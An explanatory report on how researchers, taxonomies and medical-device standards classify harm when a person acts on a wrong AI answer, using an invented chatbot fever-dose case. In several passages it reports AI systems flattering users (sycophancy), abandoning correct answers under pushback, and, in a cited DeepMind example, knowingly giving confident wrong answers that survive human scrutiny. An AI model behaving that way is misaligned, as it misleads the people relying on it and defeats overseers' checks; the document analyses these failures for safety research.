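# Where AI safety research ends and misuse by human users begins

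## What misuse, overreliance and model failure mean

People ask AI systems about medicine, law, money and software, and the systems sometimes answer wrongly. When someone believes a wrong answer and acts on it, they can cause harm that nobody intended. Engineers, regulators, courts and AI safety researchers have no agreed way of classifying such cases. Whether they count the system's error or the person's act as the failure matters a good deal for research, law and design.

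In an invented case, a father asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms. The chatbot gives a fluent, friendly reply, but the dose is twice what it should be. The father does not check the bottle, which lists the right dose, and the child ends up in hospital. The chatbot produced a false number, the company behind it let it answer dosing questions without any reminder to read the label, and the father skipped a check that takes ten seconds. Further facts about that evening will not settle who or what failed, because the answer depends on what one counts as a failure, and people use the terms for failure, especially "misuse", to mean different things.

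The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, the program that turns inputs into predictions or text, from a system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat interface. A developer trains the model, a deployer uses it in a product or an organisation, and a user reads the output and acts on it. One company may be both developer and deployer. But if a pharmacy chain rents a model from an AI laboratory and builds its own chatbot around it, different firms are responsible for the false number and the missing reminder.

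In the plainest sense, a model failure is a wrong or misleading output. Bengio and colleagues use a somewhat different term, malfunction, for a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. The doubled dose is a malfunction because nobody intended it, but the friendly tone is harder to classify that way. The developer may have trained the model to sound reassuring, in which case the tone worked as intended, even if the reassurance is why the father never picked up the bottle.

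### Two meanings of "misuse"

Suppose a spokesman for the company calls the father's evening "a case of misuse". Specialists in human factors would interpret that remark differently from most people who write about AI risk. Human factors is the engineering discipline that designs equipment and procedures around how people perceive, direct their attention and make mistakes.

The human-factors sense of misuse comes from a 1997 paper on automation by Parasuraman and Riley, of the Catholic University of America and the Honeywell Technology Center. They used four terms to describe how people deal with automation. Use is when an operator voluntarily turns automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead an operator to stop monitoring or make bad decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and is commonly caused by false alarms. They noted that designers often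 overlook how false alarms can outnumber real ones when faults are rare. In an invented example, if a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000 and the alarm sounds by mistake in one faultless hour out of 100, the operator hears about ten false alarms for every real one and has good reason to stop listening.

The fourth term, abuse, applies to designers and managers, not operators. Designers commit it when they automate a function, and managers when they install the automation, without due regard for how it affects the people who must work with it. Parasuraman and Riley added that abuse can promote misuse. So in this tradition "misuse" refers to the operator's behaviour, regardless of who caused it.

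Later researchers kept this usage. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, used "misuse" to mean relying too much on automated aids. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, applied it to people who "inadvertently" break the assumptions the automation rests on. The US road-safety regulator still uses the word this way. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, quote its phrase "foreseeable driver misuse" from an investigation of Tesla crashes.

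In writing on AI risk, "misuse" usually implies intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety strategy, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing a system to do harm against the developer's wishes. For example, a hacker might use it to attack critical infrastructure. Draft guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, describe the risk that models will be "deliberately misused to cause harm". The word "deliberately" suggests that "misuse" alone doesn't always imply intent. A survey of experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), groups misuse with malicious actors and puts overreliance under a different heading.

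A human-factors engineer would take the spokesman's "misuse" to mean that the father relied on the chatbot beyond what it could do, and would ask why the product made that so easy. An AI-risk researcher would take it to mean that somebody set out to poison a child. The remedies that Shah and colleagues list for misuse in their sense, such as training models to refuse harmful requests, vetting users and monitoring for threat actors, would not help an ordinary parent with an ordinary question. Using the word can also shift blame from the product's design to someone outside the company without anyone arguing for it. Bengio and colleagues avoid this confusion by writing "malicious use" when the harm is intended. From here on, this report uses "malicious use" to mean using an AI system in order to cause harm, and uses "misuse" only when reporting how others use the word.

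### Trust, reliance and automation bias

The father's behaviour was overreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes overreliance as relying on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, for more than its capabilities warrant, either by accepting an incorrect output or by handing over a decision that the user should have kept. The paper treats overreliance strictly as behaviour, so a person who is very confident in a chatbot but checks every figure has not overrelied on it.

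The feeling is trust, which Lee and See define as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They argue that trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. People may also rely on a system despite doubting it, since, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, they also rely on systems to save time or effort. The father may have doubted the number and followed it anyway because it was three in the morning.

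Automation bias, which sits between the attitude and the act, is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own knowledge or over evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, as the father did even though the contrary evidence was printed on the bottle. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. The father would have made this error if he had typed in the child's other medicines, received no warning about a dangerous combination and looked no further. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in.

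In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both errors in the laboratory. Eighty undergraduates worked through a simplified flight simulation in which they tracked a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six more. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students who never had one. They followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, about 65%, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

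In a questionnaire afterwards, the students estimated on average that the aid's directives were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They underestimated the aid and still followed it when their instruments contradicted it. This result needs caution because the students were in a simulation with nothing at stake, and they gave their estimates after watching the aid go wrong. But it counts against the idea that people overrely on a machine only because they think too highly of it, and against the hope that a general warning ("this system can make mistakes") will prevent overreliance. Expertise may not prevent it either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, reports complacency towards automation among experts as well as novices when other tasks compete for their attention, and finds that simple practice does not cure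 it.

An act of overreliance can still be reasonable. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, discusses an example from Fok and Weld in which a person gets a type of decision right 60% of the time and has an AI that gets it right 99.999% of the time. If that person is unsure and follows the AI when it happens to be wrong, following it was still a sound policy despite the bad outcome. The father cannot claim quite the same defence. A check is worth making when the chance of an error multiplied by the resulting loss exceeds the effort of checking, and his check needed only ten seconds.

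### Estimating the harm

A rough estimate keeps the machine's part and the person's part in view together:

expected harm = number of outputs × share that are wrong × acceptance rate × average loss

The acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that users act on, and the average loss is the damage per wrong output acted on. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 10% of them are wrong, and users act on 30% of the wrong ones, resulting in 30 harmful acts. The developer then releases a better model that is wrong only 5% of the time. Users have grown used to good answers and now act on 70% of the wrong ones, so the number of harmful acts per 1,000 answers rises to 35 even though the error rate has halved.

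If the number of outputs and the average loss stay fixed, harm rises whenever the acceptance rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In this example, halving the error rate raises harm once acceptance passes 60%. Since acceptance cannot exceed 100%, halving the error rate cannot raise harm this way among users who already accept more than half of the wrong answers. At the 65% that Skitka recorded for wrong directives, it would have reduced harm even if the students had then accepted every wrong directive. The paradox requires users who start out fairly vigilant and then relax. The number of outputs and the average loss have no such ceiling, though, and both may grow as people bring more questions, and more important ones, to a system that has served them well.

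Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people are likely to accept wrong answers more often as systems become more capable, because the remaining errors look more convincing and are harder to detect. This is more an argument than a measurement, and their closest evidence is a classification of 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, covering 2015 to 2025. Incidents involving overreliance became more numerous as AI spread, and their share of all incidents did not fall as models improved. These reports can't give an acceptance rate, because nobody knows how many wrong answers people ignored, but they suggest that better models have not eliminated the problem so far.

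The estimate also leaves out the benefit of correct answers. Skitka's students with the aid got about 89 of the 100 events right, and those without it about 84, even though the aided students made errors that the others did not. A more accurate chatbot that causes five more harmful acts may still be worth having if people also act on more of its 950 correct answers, but its error rate alone does not show that it is safer.

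### Why the factors do not divide between model and user

The model and the user each affect both the share of wrong outputs and the rate at which users accept outputs. This makes it hard to leave the first to AI researchers and the second to teachers and employers.

A model's style affects whether users accept its answers. Users often treat the fluency, length and speed of an answer as signs that it is accurate, according to Passi and colleagues. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, also makes a wrong answer welcome when it matches what the user already believed. Tone can also reduce accuracy. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed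 about the same. If, again with invented numbers, a warmer style raised the chatbot's error rate from 10% to 20% and its users' acceptance rate from 30% to 45%, harmful acts per 1,000 answers would rise from 30 to 90, with almost no change in standard test scores.

Users also affect the error rate. Passi and colleagues report a study in which prompts that expressed high certainty led to less accurate answers. They also note that when someone asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" after a correct reply, the model may apologise and switch to a wrong one. A father who double-checked the dose by asking the chatbot again could end up worse informed than one who did not.

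The product around the model also affects how often users accept incorrect outputs. In an experiment by Goyal and colleagues, summarised in the same synthesis, users agreed with 61% of incorrect outputs when they had no background information and 47% when the system supplied some. On the estimate above, that removes nearly a quarter of the harm without changing the answers. The gain is fragile, because the background explanations also made users more confident in their own judgment when the explanations were wrong.

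Ibrahim and colleagues therefore sort the causes of overreliance into three interacting groups: model, system and user. The model factors are human-like language, sycophancy and expressions of certainty. The system factors are explanations, interface design and friction, meaning small obstacles such as an extra click before a risky step. The user factors are cognitive capacity, experience and cognitive biases. In the father's case, the model factor was the confident, friendly sentence, the system factor was the missing reminder about the label, and the user factors were tiredness and perhaps a run of earlier answers that had turned out fine. The grouping is useful because it shows who could have changed each factor. It doesn't measure how much each one contributed, and since they interact, there may be no single correct way to divide the blame.

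It also leaves little room for the organisation in which a person works. Kahn and colleagues divide the causes of automation bias into the user, the technical design and the organisation. This groups the model with the product around it and puts procedures, training and oversight in a separate category. They cite the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. The system involved no AI and could not flatter its users, yet people accepted its figures despite substantial evidence against them and believed that hundreds of postmasters had become thieves. A parent alone in a kitchen has no employer to rely on or blame, but a nurse may be influenced more by her hospital's expectation that she follow the software than by the model's tone.

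## How risk taxonomies classify a wrong answer that someone acted on

A risk taxonomy is a list of categories with a rule for sorting cases into them. Companies use taxonomies to decide which team handles a problem, database maintainers to count incidents, and research groups to define what they will study. Depending on the taxonomy, the father's case is an accident, a mistake, a malfunction, a hallucination or a case of overreliance. These labels rarely contradict one another, because they describe different aspects of the case, but they cause confusion when someone treats one of them as a complete description.

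### Sorting by what people intended

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an early and influential agenda for technical research, defines an accident as unintended harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of an AI system. The doubled dose qualifies because the developer wanted correct answers and the chatbot produced a harmful one. The paper also suggests possible causes: training may have rewarded reassurance when the developer wanted accuracy, checking every medical answer during training may have been too expensive, or the father's question may have been unlike anything in the training data.

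"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" hardly covers people who act on a wrong answer. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase while crossing a room. The robot can break the vase without anyone believing what it says, whereas a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine hurts no one until a person measures out that dose.

By 2019, analysts commonly divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe misuse as unethical use of AI, most clearly with a malicious motive, and accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. By these definitions, the dose again counts as an accident. But they complain that both labels draw attention to the last step in the causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved.

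Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the example of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

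Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore add a structural perspective, with a rough test for when it is needed. If a change in one person's or one firm's behaviour would have made the harm much less likely, the accident and misuse perspectives are adequate. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the cause lies in the incentives and surroundings that everyone shares. The father's case gives both results, depending on how widely one looks. If he had read the bottle, his child would have been fine, but that would not change how many other parents skip the label next month. And if chatbot companies leave out reminders because customers prefer a smoother product, a single company that puts them back may lose customers without reducing the overall risk much.

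In the Google DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues sort risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In a mistake, the AI system's output causes harm, but the system did not know the output would lead to consequences the developer did not intend. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against the developer's intent. One of the paper's examples is a system that gives confident answers it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny.

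The doubled dose is a mistake if the model had the number wrong. But suppose the father wrote that he was about to give 10 millilitres and asked whether that was right, and the chatbot agreed, even though the same model reliably answers 5 millilitres when asked neutrally. The correct dose was then in some sense available to the model, so the case is closer to misalignment, although the father would have read the same reassuring sentence either way.

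This distinction matters for research because the DeepMind paper works on misuse and misalignment and leaves the other two groups aside. It argues that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should reduce mistakes, and that mistakes are less likely to cause severe harm. The paper is about harm on a scale that would affect humanity, not cases like one child's overdose. It also acknowledges that the groups overlap and that real cases will often involve more than one. Still, anyone who applied the scheme to everyday harms would include the father's case in the research programme or exclude it based on a fact about the model that neither he nor the hospital could observe.

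The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into three broad groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The wrong number that the chatbot gave the father is a malfunction, which the report covers under reliability. His deference to it is automation bias, which the report covers under risks to human autonomy, a type of systemic risk. The two therefore fall into different chapters, although neither would have hurt the child without the other.

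### Sorting by where the fault lies

Other schemes start from where something went wrong. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024) lists twelve risks, two of which fit. One is confabulation, meaning false content that a system states confidently and that may mislead users. The other, "Human-AI Configuration", covers arrangements of, or interactions between, a person and an AI system that can lead to automation bias or overreliance. This category suits the missing reminder about the label because it places the problem in the arrangement without presuming that either party is at fault. But it is very broad, also covering people who avoid a good system and people who become emotionally attached to one, so a hospital that wanted to fix dosing errors would learn little from a count of cases in it.

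IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks by origin into four categories: input, which includes training data; inference, which includes attacks on a running model; output; and non-technical risks. The dose could match several entries, all under output. "Hallucination" covers content that is factually inaccurate relative to the model's training data or input. "Incomplete advice" covers advice given without enough information, and the entry mentions incorrect medical advice that a user acts on. The father gave his child's weight, but children's fever medicine comes in different strengths. The entry fits exactly if he left out the strength and the chatbot guessed it, but less well if he supplied everything and the chatbot miscalculated. "Improper usage" would apply if the pharmacy chain had used a model designed for another purpose to answer dosing questions.

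The atlas also lists over- and under-reliance under output, though reliance is something a person does. Bagehorn and colleagues define over-reliance as accepting a model's output when that output is likely to be incorrect. Ibrahim and colleagues require only that the output be incorrect. If the chatbot gets nine dosing questions in ten right and the father has no special reason for doubt, he over-relied according to Ibrahim and colleagues' definition but arguably not according to IBM's. IBM's definition is fairer to someone who followed a sensible policy and was unlucky, but it is harder to apply because the coder has to estimate how likely an error was before anyone knew the outcome.

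The atlas also links its entries to similar ones in other taxonomies. It links hallucination to NIST's "confabulation" and to "Overreliance", an entry in a list of risks compiled by OWASP, a software-security organisation. Confabulation is a fault in the output, while overreliance is the behaviour of the person who reads it. The links are reasonable for a company looking for relevant safeguards, but they would mislead anyone who treated the entries as equivalent when adding up incidents across the lists.

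The largest of these schemes is the MIT AI Risk Repository, for which Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. It has 24 subdomains, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reprints their definitions. At least three describe the dose:

- Subdomain 3.1, "False or misleading information", concerns systems that inadvertently produce incorrect information, and includes physical harm to people who make decisions based on false beliefs.
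- Subdomain 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use", concerns users who trust or rely on AI systems, and includes harm from inappropriate use in critical situations such as a medical emergency.
- Subdomain 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", concerns systems that fail to perform reliably, especially in critical applications.

Slattery and colleagues put each risk only in its most relevant subdomain, so that it is counted once, but the definitions do not determine which of the three is most relevant here. A coder who focuses on the number will choose 3.1 or 7.3, while one who focuses on the unread bottle will choose 5.1.

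### Which entity caused the harm?

The repository also classifies causes by entity (AI, human or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). In the father's case, the entity is hard to code.

One coder writes "AI" because the chatbot produced a false number, the father asked a sensible question, and with a correct answer the child would have stayed at home. Another writes "human" because the chatbot only displayed text, while the father measured out the medicine with the right dose printed on the bottle in his hand. Both have read the definitions carefully. The usual test for a cause, which is whether the harm would have happened without it, supports both answers because it identifies necessary conditions but doesn't provide a way to choose between them.

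A coder needs another rule to choose, and there are several candidates. A coder who looks for the last free decision before the harm would choose the father. One who looks for the most abnormal event would choose the chatbot if it is usually right, and perhaps the father if most parents check. One who looks for whoever could have prevented the harm most easily might choose the company, since one line of text would reach every parent at once. The scheme counts the company as human, so the second and third coders could both write "human" and mean different people. Coders can use "Other" for ambiguous cases, but using it whenever a person and a machine both contributed would put much of the subject in that category.

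The remaining fields are also hard to code. The father intended to give that amount of medicine but did not intend the overdose. The harm came after deployment, but training may have produced the friendly tone long before. The coding can also depend on wording, because the repository codes descriptions of risks that Slattery and colleagues found in documents, and different documents can describe the same kind of incident differently. "Chatbots may give unsafe dosing advice" suggests the code for AI, while "Parents may follow chatbot advice without checking" suggests the code for human.

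| Scheme | Where the doubled dose lands | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Accident | Whether a poorly designed system caused harm that nobody intended |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, with a structural cause if competition explains the missing reminder | Whether a change in one party's behaviour would have lowered the risk |
| Shah and colleagues | Mistake, or misalignment if the model had the right dose | What the system knew about its output |
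| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction; the father's deference belongs with systemic risks | Whether the system worked as its developer or user intended |
| NIST's *Generative AI Profile* | Confabulation and Human-AI Configuration | Whether one looks at the content or at the arrangement around it |
| MIT repository, subdomains | 3.1, 5.1 or 7.3 | Which description the coder finds most relevant |
| MIT repository, causal codes | AI or human; unintentional; after deployment | Which necessary condition the coder treats as the cause |
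| Bagehorn and colleagues | Output: hallucination, incomplete advice or over-reliance | Where the risk originates, then what information the model had |

### The quarrel over "accident" and "misuse"

None of these schemes has a category for carelessness. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this omission does damage. He is writing about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and he expects most of it to come from reckless or negligent deployment under competitive pressure. He argues that "accident" makes such a disaster sound unforeseeable and absolves the people who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests that someone wanted the outcome. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but neither word describes the many people who will accept some risk to everyone for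 a large benefit to themselves.

Several researchers disputed what "accident" implies. John Wentworth replied that he associates the word with a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, which is how he understands industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, later first author of the DeepMind paper, noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more forgiving, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point but answered that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them towards less caution.

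Steven Byrnes defended the distinction as a teaching aid. He wrote that newcomers tend to assume a warning about AI catastrophe is about people using AI to kill, even after he has repeatedly told them that he means a system whose makers never wanted anyone to die. He needs a word for the second kind of catastrophe. He also noted that the presidential commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame.

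Rob Bensinger thought the idea behind the term "accident" was natural enough, since it separates bad outcomes the developers intended from those they did not. He rejected "recklessness" as a replacement because researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the warning was about someone else. Attention would then shift from the properties of the AI system to the psychology of its makers. He thought the real problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor, like a broken plate.

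Krueger's critics have the stronger argument about the word "accident". In ordinary usage, people can be at fault for accidents, and the examples from aviation and nuclear power are hard to dismiss. But Krueger clarified that he objects mainly to treating "accident" and "misuse" as covering every case, and Byrnes came to agree with him on that, at least for existential risk. Byrnes's counterexample was a war in which both sides use advanced AI as they intended and humanity dies in the crossfire. The systems did what their designers asked, and he would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse.

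That narrower objection also applies to the father's case, although the participants were arguing about catastrophes. Suppose the company had tested its chatbot before release, found that one dosing answer in 50 was wrong, and released it anyway because a competitor was about to launch. Most people would judge the company more harshly than if it had tested honestly and found nothing. *Concrete Problems* would still class the dose as an accident. Shah and colleagues would still call it a mistake, because their rule depends on what the AI system knew, not what the company knew. IBM's atlas would still put it under output. Only the structural perspective would take the competitor into account.

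The MIT code for intent becomes unclear here because it separates expected from unexpected outcomes of pursuing a goal, and the company expected some wrong doses but did not want any. Krueger raised the same difficulty when he asked Bensinger whether "intend" meant that developers sought an outcome or merely that they could predict it. "Unintended" covers both a firm that was unlucky and one that read its own test results and went ahead. Product-safety law has a separate term, foreseeable misuse, for some of the cases that a firm can predict but does not want. It seems right to keep intention as one field in a classification, since deliberate poisoning and an honest question need different remedies. What the developer and deployer knew, and what pressures they were under, should probably be recorded separately.

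### Counting cases and ranking the risk

The dispute over the causing entity also affects the statistics. Ibrahim and colleagues gave the title and description of each of their 1,339 incidents to three language models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with identical instructions. They counted an incident as overreliance only if all three models agreed, which left 147 incidents, or about 11%.

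The models were instructed to include cases in which people followed an AI system without checking it, and to exclude malicious use, such as scams, and systems that "simply made errors" without human overreliance. Whether a report headed "Chatbot doubles child's fever dose" counted could therefore depend on whether its writer mentioned that nobody had checked the dose against the bottle. Journalists and database editors in effect made the first classification when they chose which details to include, and they had no instructions for doing so.

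To check the labels, one of the researchers read 100 incidents without seeing how the models had labelled them. The researcher and the models agreed on 78. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53, conventionally a moderate score. Precision and recall were both 0.70, meaning that the researcher confirmed about 70% of the incidents the models had labelled as overreliance, and the models had labelled about 70% of those the researcher identified.

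These figures suggest that 147 may be well short of what a human reader would count. They imply that the reader confirmed 26 of the 37 positive labels in the sample and found overreliance in 11 of the 63 incidents that the models had labeled negative. If the sample was typical of each group, a reader of the whole database would confirm about 103 of the 147 and find about 208 more among the other 1,192. That would bring the total to around 310 incidents, or 23%, roughly double the published count. This is a rough projection from one person's reading of 100 cases. The paper also describes the sample as 50 positive and 50 negative labels, but its results table gives 37% positive, and the paper does not explain the difference.

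The finding that overreliance's share of incidents stayed steady over the years deserves the same caution. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the labels good enough to show a broad trend, but say that comparing rates between categories, or testing for a change at a particular date, would require several human raters and a larger sample. The yearly series therefore can't establish that a particular model release made people more careless. It also includes only incidents that people reported to the database, so a father who gives his child a double dose will not appear there if the child sleeps it off.

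Expert opinion on priorities depends just as much on the choice of category. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the 24 MIT subdomains. Of the 272 experts, 111 claimed expertise in overreliance and unsafe use. Overreliance ranked eighth when all 272 could name up to three risks that worried them most over the next five years, but 20th when the experts in each subdomain estimated how severe its harm would be.

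The study offers two possible reasons for the gap. People may worry more about prominent risks outside their own field, or they may care about things the severity scale doesn't capture. The scale does rate individual injuries low. One child who spends a night in hospital and recovers counts as "minor" physical harm, the second of five levels, while "catastrophic" begins above one million deaths. The experts were estimating total harm over five years, so many separate overdoses could still add up to a higher level. A large total may be harder to imagine when it comes from many unrelated overdoses than from a single cyberattack, though the study did not test that explanation.

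False or misleading information, subdomain 3.1, ranked fifth for severity, with a mean of 3.44 out of 5. The father's case fits its definition as well as it fits that of 5.1, overreliance. A policymaker can therefore find the same harm in the top five or 15 places lower, depending on whether they classify it by the system's output or by the reader's reliance on it. The comparison is imperfect, because different groups of experts rated the two subdomains and 3.1 also covers errors that nobody acts on.

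The panel did not take the heading "overreliance" to mean that users were to blame. For nearly all 24 risks, the experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, and users at most a moderate one. They rated users as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and health care's vulnerability to overreliance as 4 out of 5. These are the opinions of people who chose to answer a survey about AI risk, 79% of them from Europe or North America. The study describes disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values that more data would not settle. One expert on overreliance objected to putting so much weight on developers, writing that firms that buy or license a model "can and will ignore even effective mitigations" and are responsible when they do. On that view, if the AI laboratory had supplied a reminder to read the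 label and the pharmacy chain had switched it off, the chain would be at fault for the missing reminder.

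## How product safety rules separate user error from design fault

Product safety rules need a firmer line between user error and design fault than a risk taxonomy does, because a manufacturer has to know before anyone gets hurt which human mistakes it must design against. The line is clearest for medical devices, where engineers have set it out in written definitions.

### The definitions for medical devices

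The two most important international standards are IEC 62366-1 (International Electrotechnical Commission), which covers usability, and ISO 14971 (International Organization for Standardization), which covers risk management.

*Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (IEC, 2015) defines normal use as operating a device according to its instructions, or to generally accepted practice if it has none. Normal use includes mistakes. A use error is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. IEC adds that use errors can often indicate flaws in the design of the user interface, which includes everything the user deals with, even the labels and the manual.

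Use counts as abnormal only if the user consciously and deliberately goes against normal use and no further reasonable interface measure could control the risk. IEC gives reckless use, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information as examples. The usability process can identify the risks of abnormal use, but it does not assess or reduce them.

ISO's *Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019) has a different category, reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the manufacturer did not intend "but which can result from readily predictable human behaviour". It can be intentional or unintentional, and it covers professionals as well as lay people. "Misuse" here does not imply malice. Britain's MHRA, in its *Guidance on applying human factors and usability engineering to medical devices* (2021), similarly advises manufacturers to read "misuse" in a 2007 European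 directive as use error rather than abnormal use.

Put together, the definitions amount to five questions:

1. Did the device work as its maker designed it to? If it malfunctioned, IEC does not count the unexpected result as a use error.
2. Did something the user did, or failed to do, lead to a result that the maker did not intend or the user did not expect? If not, this was correct use, even if the user departed harmlessly from the instructions.
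3. Did the user knowingly and deliberately go against normal use? If not, this was a use error, and the maker has to deal with it in the design.
4. Could the maker reasonably have done more through the interface to control the risk? If not, a deliberate violation is abnormal use.
5. Could the act result from readily predictable human behaviour? If so, it belongs in the maker's risk analysis under ISO 14971, even if it was deliberate.

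### One nurse, three mistakes

Suppose a nurse is using an infusion pump, a machine that delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. The pump is working properly, but she misreads 1.5 millilitres an hour as 15 and turns the rate down, so the patient gets too little of the drug. This is a use error because she did not mean to break any rule. The IEC treats turning the rate down as the error and the misreading as its cause, which leads the engineer to examine why the decimal point on the display was so hard to see.

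Now suppose a colleague programmed the pump, and the nurse is supposed to compare the dose with the prescription before she presses start. With four other patients waiting, she skips the check, and the dose is wrong. She knew she was meant to check, so this is abnormal use only if no reasonable change to the interface could have controlled the risk. If the pump could reasonably have required her to scan the prescription before it started, skipping the check isn't abnormal use.

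Medtec China's *Why human factors terminology needs updating* argues that deliberate but preventable acts fall into a "chasm" between normal and abnormal use, and that manufacturers may then ignore them as out of scope. In one of its examples, a patient's relative changes the settings on a ventilator although she knows that only a technologist should. This isn't obviously normal use, because she broke the instructions, but a login screen would have stopped her. The article proposes dropping the term "normal use" and limiting "abnormal use" to abuse.

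The gap is probably smaller than the article suggests. A note to IEC's definition counts an intended but erroneous action as a use error unless it is abnormal use, and a skipped check can be read as such an action. A more worrying clause in the 2015 text counts conscious disregard of safety information as abnormal use, beyond the interface's control. A pump maker could print "always check the dose" in the manual and then claim that nurses who skip the check fall outside the usability process.

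IEC limits a manufacturer's reliance on safety information in two ways. The manufacturer must first try to make the device inherently safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on safety information. It must also establish that the intended users can notice and understand the information where they work, and that it supports correct use. A sentence on page 40 of a manual that nobody opens on a busy ward would probably not meet this requirement. When a participant in a usability test departs from the instructions, IEC's guidance is to interview her afterwards. If she understood the right procedure and decided against it, it was abnormal use. If she didn't know the procedure, the documentation or training is probably inadequate. The classification therefore depends heavily on how she remembers her reasons, even if she is tired.

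American regulators separate user error from design fault a little differently. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) lists inappropriate user habits among the hazards a manufacturer should manage, if the manufacturer anticipated them and could have guarded against them but didn't. Skipping a check on a crowded ward fits that description well.

In the third variant, the nurse switches off the pump's alarm because it keeps sounding for no reason, and later misses a blocked line. Johner Institute, a German consultancy on device regulation, uses a closely similar case as its example of abnormal use, in which a hospital technician disables a ventilator's safety alarms to stop them distracting people. But staff who silence a nuisance alarm are behaving predictably, and Parasuraman and Riley described the pattern in 1997. The pump maker therefore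 still has to consider the act under ISO 14971. IEC also notes that manufacturers must still consider measures outside the interface when use is abnormal. One such measure would be a better sensor that produces fewer false alarms, which might remove the nurse's reason for switching the alarm off.

The Johner Institute explains the difference between the standards by contrasting a "good user", who forgets, misunderstands or loses concentration, with a "bad user", who knowingly ignores an instruction. IEC 62366-1 covers good users, and ISO 14971 covers both kinds as long as their behaviour is predictable. Neither standard requires a manufacturer to plan for unforeseeable behaviour, such as a surgeon using a disposable scalpel made for general surgery for experimental work on nerves.

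### When the device is wrong and the user complies

None of the three variants involved the nurse following a wrong recommendation from the pump. Overreliance on an AI system usually takes that form, and the device definitions fit cases like that badly.

If the father's chatbot counted as a medical device and its wrong number were a malfunction, the doubled dose would not be a use error under IEC's definition, and his failure to read the bottle would not affect the classification. But a language model that its maker expects to get one dosing answer in 50 wrong hasn't broken down when it produces that answer. If the chatbot was performing as its designers expected, the father's act becomes the use error, since he measured out a dose and got a result he did not expect. The classification therefore depends on whether a chatbot that gives wrong answers at an expected rate counts as working.

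FDA's definition of use error excludes cases caused solely by device failure, and its guidance recognises hazards that involve both use and device failure. The chatbot's false number and the father's skipped check can therefore both count as causes. However, the definition also requires the user to have acted differently from what the manufacturer expected. If the company expected parents to follow the chatbot's answer without looking at the label, the father did what it expected, and the failure is the device's alone. A company that designs for quick, unquestioning use would struggle to call that use an error afterwards.

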